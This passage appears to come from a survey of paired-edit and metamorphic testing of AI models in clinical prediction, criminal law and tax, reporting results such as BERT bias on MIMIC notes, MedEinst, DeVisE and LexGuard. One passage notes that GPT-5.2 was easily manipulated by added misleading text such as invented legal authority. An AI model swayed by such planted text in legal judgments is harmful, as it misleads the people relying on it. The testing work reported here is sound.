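|---|---|---|---|
| Pair a question with its paraphrase | duplicates | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| Change a name in one question only | not duplicates | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Keep one question's first word and names, and replace the rest | not duplicates | 30.0 | 32.8 |

A model that answered "not duplicates" every time would pass the last two tests and fail every case in the first. Testers therefore need edits for each possible correct answer.

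The expected effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed the same name in both questions instead of one, they expected the prediction to stay the same, and the models failed in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases.

### Patient characteristics as risk factors and sources of bias

Any fluent speaker knows how an insult should affect a tweet's sentiment, but predicting how a patient's age, sex or ethnicity should affect a medical answer takes specialist knowledge, and the effect varies with the question. These characteristics can be real risk factors, but they are also known sources of bias in health care, and a model trained on past records may have learned both the real risks and the bias.

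| Edit | Output | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| A man becomes a woman | Probability of a urinary tract infection | Rises |
| A man becomes a woman | Priority in emergency triage | Usually no change |
| The patient's race changes | Pain medication for a patient who needs it | No change |
| The patient becomes ten years older | Risk of death in intensive care | Must not fall |

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), a study of emergency triage, argues that sex and race should not affect how soon a patient is seen. It also notes that some symptoms differ between the sexes, so sex is highly relevant to diagnosis and treatment. Urgency is hard to separate from diagnosis. For example, lower abdominal pain in a woman of childbearing age can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency and can't be the cause in a man.

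Requiring equal outputs for every group can be a mistake. According to *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), this requirement may make a model ignore relevant clinical features associated with race. The study tests whether models rely on race when it is irrelevant to the task. In its pain-medication cases, every patient should receive the drug, so it is clearly an error if the model recommends against it after the patient's race is changed.

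Some researchers let clinicians decide, case by case, whether an edit should change the advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) counts a change in a model's advice only where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the edit. Another option is to test both for changes that should occur and for changes that should not. Each benchmark in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), which covers general rather than medical questions, has 1,000 questions that call for treating groups differently and 1,000 that call for treating them the same. A model that ignores group membership would do badly on the first set.

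### Rewriting 9,829 admission notes

An early medical adaptation of CheckList set no expectations for how predictions should change. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) tested three versions of BERT: BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT. All three were trained on the same hospital records to predict a patient's diagnoses and risk of dying in hospital. They differed mainly in the medical text used for pretraining.

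The researchers took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and rewrote every note for each patient group. To change a patient's gender, they replaced the description and all the pronouns. They also tried every age from 18 to 89, plus the database's label for patients over 90, and compared notes that named one of four ethnic groups with notes that mentioned no ethnicity. The groups therefore contained identical cases apart from the characteristic under test. However, automatic edits like these could produce an impossible patient, such as a man with a history of pregnancy.

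For each diagnosis, they calculated how far a group's average prediction lay from that of the other groups:

cᵢ = pᵢ − (1/N) Σ pⱼ, summed over all groups j other than i

Here pᵢ is the average predicted probability for group i, and N is the number of other groups. A positive value means the model gives the diagnosis a higher probability when the note describes a patient from group i.

Van Aken and her co-authors deliberately left correct answers out of the formula because hospital records show only one possible course of treatment and probably reflect existing biases in diagnosis and care. Leaving out the recorded outcomes also let them study groups that hardly appear in the data.

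#### Gender

The table shows the average predicted risk of death in per cent.

| Gender in the note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| Male | 33.3 | 24.5 | 12.1 |
| Transgender | 32.6 | 22.9 | 11.7 |

All three models predicted a lower risk for patients described as transgender. Applying the formula to these figures gives deviations of −0.8 percentage points for PubMedBERT, −1.3 for CORe and −0.3 for BioBERT. The training data contained only seven transgender cases. The researchers suggest that most of those patients were young, which would make the models underestimate the risk for older transgender patients.

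These differences are small, especially compared with the gap between the models, whose average predicted risk for the same patients ranged from 12% to 33%. But averages can hide larger effects. If a model raised the predicted risk for half the patients and lowered it by the same amount for the rest, the deviation would be zero.

#### Age and ethnicity

The models responded to age very differently. BioBERT predicted almost the same risk of death at every age except under the label for patients over 90. PubMedBERT's predicted risk rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90. CORe's predictions followed the training data most closely and reproduced many of its irregular peaks and dips.

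The age curves for diagnoses were more alike, with the predicted risk of kidney failure rising with age and that of drug abuse falling. They also had odd jumps, such as a higher predicted risk of irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74, apparently because the models had learned about each age separately and did not treat nearby ages as similar.

Mentioning any ethnicity, including White, slightly lowered all three models' predicted risk of death. CORe and BioBERT also lowered the probability of many diagnoses when a note described the patient as African American. Van Aken and her co-authors warn that this pattern could lead to worse treatment.

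#### Accuracy and plausibility

PubMedBERT was the most accurate of the three models, but the patterns in its predictions were not the most medically plausible. Its AUROC for predicting deaths was 84.28%, against 84.04% for CORe and 82.55% for BioBERT. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. PubMedBERT was also the most accurate at predicting diagnoses, but those predictions were more sensitive to gender and ethnicity than the other models' were.

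That finding does not extend to the risk of death, where CORe's averages varied more with gender and ethnicity than PubMedBERT's. PubMedBERT's lead over CORe was also only about a quarter of a percentage point. The results therefore show that the same patient characteristics can affect the predictions of models with nearly equal scores quite differently, but not that accuracy causes bias.

### What a description leaves undecided

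A test needs a stated expectation before any result can count as a failure. BioBERT gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, and CORe gave African American patients lower probabilities for many diagnoses. Both are negative deviations under the formula. After seeing the results, Van Aken and her co-authors judged the difference between men and women plausible because of anatomy and the difference by ethnicity potentially harmful. Judging afterwards makes it easy to find a medical reason for any result, and it gives developers no rule for deciding whether the next version of a model is better.

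Comparing a model with its training data does not solve the problem, because the data may show a misleading trend. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied 435 bladder cancer patients from a British trial. They trained a model on tables of patient data, rather than text, to predict whether the cancer would return. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with the earliest tumour stage but in 28.4% of those at the next stage. This is probably because doctors treated the more serious cases more intensively, although the researchers could not fully separate the effects of treatment and severity.

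They made one feature of each patient worse, such as the tumour stage, and counted a failure if the predicted risk fell. They took the expected directions from published European risk guidelines. The model failed in 74.3% of cases for stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but high-risk form of the cancer. The problem did not show up in the model's accuracy or in its calibration, which measures whether predicted risks match observed rates.

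Whether this is a fault depends partly on how doctors use the model. The lower predicted risk may be accurate for patients who receive the same intensive treatment, but it would be dangerous to use it as a reason to give them less treatment or fewer check-ups. The results for the number of tumours are harder to defend, because the patients' outcomes agreed with the guidelines, yet the model's prediction still moved in the wrong direction in 19.7% of cases.

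Abbas and colleagues then retrained the model under a rule that worse disease could never lower the predicted risk. Failures fell to zero, as the rule guaranteed, and accuracy did not fall. However, tumour stage now ranked 17th of the 18 features in importance. The retrained model passed largely because it had almost stopped using tumour stage, which the lenient form of a score test allows.

### Setting the direction in advance

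Clinical guidelines can supply expected directions for many edits. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) propose 12 relations for models that predict death, deterioration or sepsis in intensive care. When an edit t makes a patient's condition worse, the predicted risk f must satisfy

f(t(x)) ≥ f(x) − 0.01

One relation requires that adding ten years to a patient's age does not lower the predicted risk of death. BioBERT's nearly flat age curve would largely satisfy this relation, even though it is medically implausible that age has almost no effect on the risk of death. Another requires that changing a patient's ethnicity shifts the predicted risk of sepsis by no more than 0.05.

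Guidelines do not always establish whether a prediction should change. In a pilot on heart disease, Wu and colleagues expected no change when they swapped a patient's sex, and their three models violated this expectation in 28% to 87% of cases. Men tend to develop coronary heart disease earlier than women, so many of these violations may be false alarms. The researchers plan to have intensive care physicians review the relations and to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement, but they ran the pilot before that review.

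Physicians can also supply the expected direction of change for individual cases. For *ER-Reason* (2025), emergency doctors used a scale from −2 to +2 to rate how each new piece of evidence, such as a laboratory result, affected the likelihood of a diagnosis. Two doctors rated each piece independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. This takes more work than applying a general rule, but it can account for the rest of the patient's history.

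#### Vital signs in DeVisE

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models with a stricter rule. They took 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and changed one vital sign at a time. They used clinical guidelines to sort the values into normal, high or low, and very high or very low. If a heart rate rose from a normal 89 beats per minute to a high 120, the predicted risk of death had to rise, so a model that never changed its prediction would fail.

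On the original notes, the predicted risk of death moved in the right direction in 67.1% of cases on average, compared with 87.9% on short template notes containing only the variables under study. The researchers suggest that the other information in a full note weakens the effect of a single vital sign. This is not always a fault, since a doctor would also weigh one abnormal reading against the rest of the record.

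A model can shift its predictions in the right direction without predicting outcomes accurately. Phi4-14B had the best directional result on full notes, at 73.1%, but predicted the actual outcome correctly for only 28% of patients. Only about 7% of the patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right about 93% of the time. Phi4-14B's predictions also hardly changed. The rule counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so a model can score well even when its predictions change too little to matter to a doctor.

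The edits have weaknesses too. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues treated very low and very high values as equally severe, although their effects on a patient can differ. They also drew values evenly from each range, and the range for a very low heart rate was 1 to 40 beats per minute. A heart rate of 5 is not medically plausible in a note that describes an alert patient, and the model might reasonably treat it as a recording error.

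For age, gender and ethnicity, the researchers again described how predictions changed without defining a correct answer. Where ethnicity made a significant difference, most models predicted longer stays in intensive care for Black patients and shorter ones for White patients. They note that this pattern matches known disparities in health care.

### Changing the decisive finding

A directional test can use a diagnosis as its stated answer. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases in which a small edit changes the correct diagnosis. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden chest pain and difficulty breathing. In the original version, he once had a collapsed lung, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The edited version replaces that history with one of a blood clot in a deep vein, so the correct diagnosis becomes a pulmonary embolism, a clot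 that has travelled to the lungs. Both versions include a family history of collapsed lungs.

The researchers started from cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely and had a language model replace the findings that distinguished one diagnosis from the other. They kept a pair of original and edited cases only if at least two of three other models classified the edited case as favouring the new diagnosis. Four physicians then reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met all the quality criteria.

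The table shows results for three of the 17 systems tested. The last three columns cover only the pairs in which the model had diagnosed the original case correctly.

| Model | Original case correct (%) | Kept the old diagnosis (%) | Gave the new diagnosis (%) | Gave another answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 60.9 | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 29.4 | 27.7 |

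GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis in more than half of these pairs and changed to another wrong one in almost a fifth. A test that checked only whether the answer changed would have counted the second group as passes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three models that checked the pairs, so at least one of them had approved the new diagnosis in each pair. Both still often failed to reach that diagnosis when tested.

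The stated answers are less certain than those in CheckList. The man with the earlier blood clot could still have a collapsed lung, and a doctor would probably order tests for both conditions. The physicians reviewed finished pairs with the intended diagnoses attached, which is easier than diagnosing the cases from scratch. Some of the answers counted as failures may be medically defensible.

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's health. Three clinicians wrote all the cases, and each pair has an original and an edited version that changes as few details as possible. After getting the original right, GPT-5.4 failed the edited case 25.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it 25.8% of the time.

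These figures are not directly comparable with the share of old diagnoses kept in *MedEinst*, because Adewuyi and colleagues count every wrong answer to the edited case. By that measure, GPT-5's failure rate in *MedEinst* would be about 71%. The newer models did much better, but they were tested on different cases, and easier cases may explain part of the gap.

The *MamaBench* figures also do not show that the models kept their first diagnosis after the cases were edited. GPT-5.4 got 22.6% of the original cases and 25.6% of the edited ones wrong, so the two sets may simply be about equally hard. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model repeated the old diagnosis, which is better evidence that it missed the change.

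### Asking the model to make the edit

In all these tests, a person or a program makes the edit and the model only answers. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi had models write the edits themselves in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2026). They gave each of six models 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. After a model answered a question, the researchers chose the first of the other options as the target. The model then had to rewrite the question with the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and answer the new version.

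One question asks for the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. Given a target of 3,000 units, MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg, which was a valid edit. In a case of bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a woman of the same age. The change was realistic, but the answer stayed the same because the patient's sex had no bearing on the tissue finding that the question asked about.

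Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3%, were valid. The other 672 failed in four ways:

- In 385 attempts (57.3%), the edit did not change the answer to the target.
- In 175 (26.0%), the model changed more of the case than necessary.
- In 104 (15.5%), the model restated the target answer instead of changing the medical facts.
- In 8 (1.2%), the output did not follow the required format.

The ability to answer questions was a poor guide to the ability to edit them.

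| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Valid edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4 | 24.7 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9 | 10.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0 | 18.0 |

The task itself may have caused some of the failures. The target was the first remaining option, whether or not a small edit could make it correct. Another option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be right only for a patient weighing 1 kg. Even an expert could not make an option like that correct with a small, realistic edit.

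The successes are also uncertain. The same model wrote the edit and answered the new question, and the only other check was by a language model, on whether the change was plausible. No clinician confirmed that the target had become the correct answer, so a model could in principle pass by making the same medical mistake in both the edit and the answer.

The study tests whether a model can write a valid edit, which requires working out which fact decides between two answers and how far that fact has to change. A directional test requires only that the model respond correctly when someone else changes the fact. A model could fail to suggest doubling the patient's weight and still calculate the right dose for a patient of 100 kg. The 25.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often these models would overlook a decisive change in a real patient's notes.

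The same researchers also added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to the start of each question and compared the answers with those to the original. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. They caution that such a change is not automatically unfair, because these characteristics can be clinically relevant. Their edit was also crude, because it described every patient as 45 years old unless the program recognised an age in the question's opening. One version of a question introduced the patient first as a 45-year-old white man and then as a 25-year-old woman. The model's answer changed for four of the six versions of that question, but either the contradiction in the text or the patient's race or sex could explain this.

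## Legal tests that pair irrelevant and material changes

A criminal statute lists the facts that make up an offence, which lawyers call its elements. Other facts should not affect whether the defendant is guilty unless they bear on a defence. A tester can therefore derive from a single rule that the verdict should change when an element changes and stay the same when a fact outside the rule changes. Legislators have often written down which facts matter in law, whereas testers in medicine need guidelines and specialist knowledge to decide whether a patient's sex matters to a diagnosis.

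### Theft, fraud and one camera

Suppose a man takes a camera worth 20,000 yuan from a market stall while the owner looks away. In China this is theft (Article 264 of the Criminal Law), not fraud (Article 266), because fraud requires the offender to deceive the owner into handing the property over. A tester can edit the case in two ways.

| Edit | New fact | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The man has a university degree. | theft |
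| Material | The man shows the owner a forged payment receipt, and the owner hands him the camera. | fraud |

The material edit leaves the man, the camera and the owner's loss unchanged. A model that answers "theft" both times has missed the deception. One that answers "robbery" the second time has changed its answer but applied the wrong law.

Whether the material edit works depends on small details. If the man asked to look at the camera and then ran off with it, he would still have deceived the owner, but this would usually not be fraud because the owner never agreed to part with the camera. The camera's value also matters because China sets a higher minimum value for criminal fraud than for criminal theft. With a cheap camera, the same edit could turn a criminal act into a non-criminal one.

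*PROSE* (2026), a study of Chinese criminal cases, uses pairs in which one changed fact makes a guilty defendant innocent. A language model checks each pair, including whether the new fact is legally sufficient, whether the other important facts stay the same, and whether the edit covers every act that could support the charge. The last check matters for repeated offences because, for example, a man who took cameras on three days but had permission on only one is still guilty.

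### Two families of change

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a general framework for such tests and applied it to Chinese criminal law. The framework divides edits into two families.

| Family | Examples | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant (label-preserving) | The defendant's gender, ethnicity or wealth; the level of the court; a paraphrase; a reference to a similar statute that does not apply | the same as before |
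| Material (label-changing) | The conduct, amount or harm; intent instead of negligence; self-defence or surrender; facts that separate similar offences, such as theft and fraud | the new correct answer |

Let x be the original case, τ an edit and f(x) the model's answer. The framework has one measure for each family:

Inv(f) = share of irrelevant edits for which f(τ(x)) = f(x)

Align(f) = share of material edits for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

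Deciding whether an edit is irrelevant or material takes legal knowledge, because the same kind of fact can be either. Chen and colleagues list the victim's characteristics as irrelevant, although the victim's age is an element of some offences. They also list unrelated earlier behaviour as irrelevant but repeat offending as material.

The size of a numerical change can determine whether it is irrelevant or material. Under the drug-trafficking rules in the study, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine without serious circumstances carries up to three years in prison, and selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. If the original case involves 2 grams, changing the amount to 9 grams does not affect the sentencing range, but changing it to 20 grams moves the case into a higher one.

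The researchers constructed 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases. The cases average 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 for the real cases in one of the study's other datasets. Each pair comes with a list of the edits, the statutes that apply before and after them, and a note on whether the statutes should differ.

Unlike the camera example, many pairs combine several edits. One bribery pair adds an intermediary, a purpose of gaining some benefit, and the defendant's surrender. The expected change is that Article 67, which covers surrender, now applies. If the model's answer changes, the tester cannot tell which of the three edits caused it. Mixed edits may also explain why, in the study's breakdown by type of edit, the correct answer changes in 16 of the 29 cases labelled "noise".

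### GPT-5.2 with and without a solver

Chen and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its own with LexGuard, their system that combines the same model with a solver. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together. LexGuard works in three steps:

1. Language models translate the statutes into formal conditions about the actor, conduct, intent, amount and so on.
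2. GPT-5.2 reads the case once as a prosecutor and once as a defence lawyer, and each time lists the facts and the statutes that might apply.
3. The solver checks which statutes have conditions that the facts satisfy, and rejects the others.

The table gives the results in per cent.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the correct statutes after an edit | 72.4 | 81.0 |
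| Change alignment | 74.3 | 83.5 |
| Exactly the right statutes after a material edit | 69.1 | 77.0 |
| Exact choice among similar statutes | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Same answer after the tester adds misleading text | 5.7 | 26.0 |

The solver-based system did better on every measure. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason through the legal elements, or giving it worked examples, raised the first score only to about 73.5%. In a separate test on real cases, removing the solver lowered LexGuard's F1 score for specific offences from 79.0 to 61.0, below the 69.9 GPT-5.2 scored on its own. The extra model calls alone therefore do not explain the gain.

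LexGuard's lead over GPT-5.2 on edited cases is uncertain. The breakdown by type of edit covers 296 cases, and LexGuard returned a usable result for about 261 of them. Its average score on those 261 is 80.9%, so the reported 81.0% probably comes from this small sample and leaves out the cases with no result. Counting the missing 35 or so as wrong would lower the score to about 71%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 72.4%. The breakdown doesn't include a matching figure for GPT-5.2 alone, which may also have had missing results.

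The formal conditions contain no variable for characteristics such as ethnicity, so these characteristics cannot affect the solver directly. They can still affect which facts GPT-5.2 extracts, and the solver cannot correct a wrong fact. In the study's worked example, a sale of 2 grams of methamphetamine, the judgment mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, which GPT-5.2 wrongly reported as previous convictions. The solver then confirmed that the rule on repeat offenders applied, although the judgment mentions no earlier prison sentence.

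### What the two measures count

Chen and colleagues require a model to give the new correct answer after a material edit, but their alignment formula measures only whether the answer changed. In the camera case, where the correct answer after the edit is "fraud", a model that moves from "theft" to "robbery" gets full credit, while one that answers "fraud" both times gets none. A program that picked one of 100 offences at random for each case would change its answer 99% of the time and so score 99%.

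The exact-match measure in the third row of the table avoids this problem. A stricter option is to give credit for a pair only if the model is right both before and after the edit. The random program would then pass about one pair in 10,000, and a model that never changed its answer would pass none.

It is also unclear which formula produced the published alignment scores. An appendix defines change alignment as the average score on cases whose correct answer changes, and that score could include credit for a partly correct list of statutes. The gap between 83.5% and 77.0% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often LexGuard changed to a wrong answer.

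The invariance scores need even more careful interpretation. The researchers measured GPT-5.2's score of 5.7% only on cases to which they had added text designed to mislead the model, such as invented legal authority or pressure to reach a particular verdict. The score shows that GPT-5.2 is easy to manipulate in this setting, but not how it responds to a paraphrase or a change in the defendant's gender.

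The scoring is also strict, because the real cases in this test have about five applicable statutes each, and adding or dropping any one counts as a change. Even before the misleading text was added, LexGuard listed exactly the right statutes in only 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the group, so some groups contain only three or four cases that could go from right to wrong. The published totals are inconsistent with these figures. In those totals, LexGuard stayed correct in 15.7% of cases, which is more than it initially got right in any group.

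### The same verdict in almost every scenario

Some models are stable because they hardly respond to the case. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found several such models in *Prompting from the bench*, which tested whether language models can help judges determine a word's "ordinary meaning". American courts often interpret a word in a statute or contract as ordinary speakers of English would understand it. In one dispute, a court had to decide whether insurance for "landscaping" covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom suggested in an opinion that language models could help with such questions because they learn from so much everyday text.

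The researchers gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance claims and asked whether the policy covered each loss. An earlier survey had put the same scenarios to more than 1,300 people. A majority answered "covered" for 84 scenarios and "not covered" for the other 54.

| Model | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 138 | 0 |
| Llama 1B, trained to follow instructions | 138 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0 | 138 |
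| Gemma 7B, trained to follow instructions | 131 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 61 |
| Majority of people | 84 | 54 |

Six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three did so in every scenario. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. Such models would do very well on an invariance test that replaced the policyholder's name. A model that always answered "covered" would also agree with the majority of people 61% of the time.

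The verdicts were no longer stable when the researchers changed the question instead of the scenario. They asked each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", asking whether the loss was *not* covered, or offering two lettered options. The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

In 129 of the 138 scenarios, the smaller instruction-trained Llama gave one verdict for five wordings of the question and the opposite verdict for the other four. This is consistent with a model that always says "yes" and always chooses option A, which would produce the same split because "yes" means "covered" in some wordings and "not covered" in others. Edits to the scenario would not reveal this pattern, so a tester also needs questions in which the same answer stands for opposite verdicts.

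These models are mostly small, old or lightly trained. GPT-4 responded to the scenarios, but it agreed with the majority of people in only 83% of them, even with a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers. In one scenario, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covered water damage from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did. Purushothama and colleagues also report a follow-up study by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 with reasoning, a much stronger model, was fairly stable across wordings but still matched human judgements poorly.

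### Relations from tax law

Tax law is well suited to paired tests because its rules produce numbers. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to derive 16 metamorphic relations from US tax authority documents. They argue that such relations suit a legal system based on precedent, in which courts should treat similar cases alike. They tested OpenTaxSolver, which is an ordinary tax preparation program rather than a language model.

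Their first relation uses the larger deduction that US law gives to people who are blind or at least 65 years old. Let x and y be two taxpayers, and let F be the refund the program calculates, with a negative number for tax still owed:

[(x and y differ only in age, x.age ≥ 65 and y.age < 65) or (x and y differ only in blindness, and x is blind)] ⇒ F(x) ≥ F(y)

The relation is worded "at least as large" because a person with a very low income may owe no tax with or without the extra deduction. The program passed all 36,255 tests of this relation for the 2020 tax year.

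Other relations require equal results. Taxpayers who itemise their deductions can deduct only the medical expenses that exceed 7.5% of their income, so expenses below that level should not change the refund. The 2021 version of the program broke this rule in 5,508 of 27,348 tests. As with the grams of methamphetamine, medical expenses become material only above a threshold.

A change in the law can turn one type of test into the other. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not receive the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes, so claiming it should have made no difference to their refund. The program failed 16,381 of 19,936 tests because it applied the credit anyway. The rules for 2021 allowed these taxpayers to claim the credit, so the tests now expected a refund at least as large as the one without the claim, rather than equal to it. The 2021 version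 passed every test without any repair to the program, because the new law matched what it already did.

*Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) notes that later researchers have expressed dozens more tax requirements in this form. But more relations do not help if they all check only the direction of a change. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) had language models write tax programs. They give the example of a rule that higher income must never mean lower tax. In their example, the correct tax on a taxable income of $20,000 is $2,168, because the first $11,600 is taxed at 10% and the rest at 12%. A faulty program that charges 12% on the whole amount calculates $2,400 but never breaks the rule.

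They therefore compare how fast the tax rises across three incomes. One test uses $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, where the rate changes from 12% to 22% at the middle figure. Between the first two incomes, the tax should rise by 12 cents per extra dollar. Between the first and the third, it should rise by about 18 cents on average. A flat-rate program gives the same figure twice and fails. The test still checks only that the second figure is higher, so a program that used 15% instead of 22% would pass. (One formula printed in the paper would miss even the flat rate, because it only requires the two figures to differ by less than 12 cents.)

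A program that contains the tax rules can supply the exact new answer. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used a collection of tax questions in which every case and statute exists both as text and as computer code. They made three kinds of edits:

- They changed numbers in a case by up to 30% and recalculated the tax.
- They changed numbers in the statutes and recalculated the tax under the new rules.
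- They paraphrased a case without changing its facts and kept the old answer.

In the yes-or-no questions about amounts, false statements are off by only 1% to 5%, so a model cannot pass just by moving its answer in the right direction. Changing the statutes exposes a model that relies on memorised law instead of the rules it is given. In the reported results, the models were unstable under these changes, and systems that translate the case into code and leave the reasoning to a solver were more robust.

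Writing the code by hand takes a lot of work, but language models can now do much of it. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms and instructions into programs, and repaired the errors using returns prepared by people. The resulting programs were correct on all 51 returns held back for testing, while the best language model working alone reached 66%. Such a program could calculate the right answer for any number of edited cases, at least for the parts of tax law that consist of arithmetic and fixed conditions.

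### Unclear terms, other jurisdictions and judges who disagree

Many legal rules cannot be written as fixed conditions. Legal philosophers call terms such as "reasonable" or "dangerous" open-textured, because their meaning is clear in some cases and uncertain in others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard handles only statutory rules and does not capture open-textured terms, case law or deliberate ambiguity.

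A tester can still use an open-textured rule if the edit moves the facts from a case clearly outside the rule to one clearly within it. For example, an edit could change driving at the speed limit on an empty road, which is not dangerous driving, to driving at twice the limit past a school at closing time, which is. Changing the speed from 10% to 20% above the limit has no certain effect on the verdict, but it may still support a directional test, since the higher speed should not make a finding of dangerous driving less likely.

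The correct answer also depends on the jurisdiction. Texas has a single offence of theft that includes obtaining property by deception, so the forged receipt in the camera case, which requires a new answer in China, would not change the name of the offence there. In Texas, the same edit would be an invariance test. The prompt therefore has to state which law applies and, as the tax credit shows, for which year. Otherwise, the test will wrongly fail a model that answers correctly under another country's law.

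Even within one jurisdiction, judges may decide similar cases differently. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. It chose this field because the law lists factors for judges to consider but does not rank them. Some models were trained on the rulings of a single judge and another on rulings by many judges. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The patterns the single-judge models learned did not transfer to other judges.

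This is indirect evidence, because no two judges decided the same case. Judges in different regions may see different families, and a judge who almost always chooses the same parent is easy to predict. But if even part of the gap comes from the judges themselves, a court's ruling is a weak answer key for a paired test, since another judge might have ruled differently on the original case. A tester could ask several judges to decide both versions and keep only the pairs on which they agree. Judges who disagree about the outcome may still agree about which way a change should push it. For example, evidence that a father has been violent towards the children should not make any judge more likely to place them with him.

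## Telling a reaction to the change from general instability

A model's advice may change when a tester changes "he" to "she" in a description of a patient, but it might also have changed if the tester had replaced a neutral word or sent the original text a second time. To show that the model reacts to gender, the tester needs evidence that gender edits change its answers more often than neutral edits do, or shift them more consistently in one direction.

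### Different answers to the same question

A language model produces text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most probable piece, so identical questions should get identical answers.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer each time they are asked the same legal question. They chose 500 decisions by US federal appeal courts in which the judges had split over who should win. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that other models could not simply recall the case. They then asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature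 0, which side should win each case. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4 |

They also tried o1 itself, which runs only at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14.

These shares are higher than the flip rate between two runs. A question with 19 answers for one party and one for the other counts as unstable, but two of those answers picked at random differ only 10% of the time. Even if every unstable question had split evenly, two runs of GPT-4o would have disagreed on about 23% of the questions. The real figure must be lower, because many of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers.

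The companies do not disclose enough to settle the cause of the instability. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that rounding plays a part. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a cloud service may run identical requests on different machines. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, and the answers in each pair differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

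Split decisions are a hard test, and a model might be steadier on routine questions. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality here, since the three models agreed with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time.

Models' answers become less stable at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested how consistently models refuse requests, reports that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. In the LLMORPH study, about one test in ten failed even though the input had not changed. A tester who runs the original text once and the edited text once will therefore record some changed answers even if the edit has no effect.

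### MedPerturb's gender and tone edits

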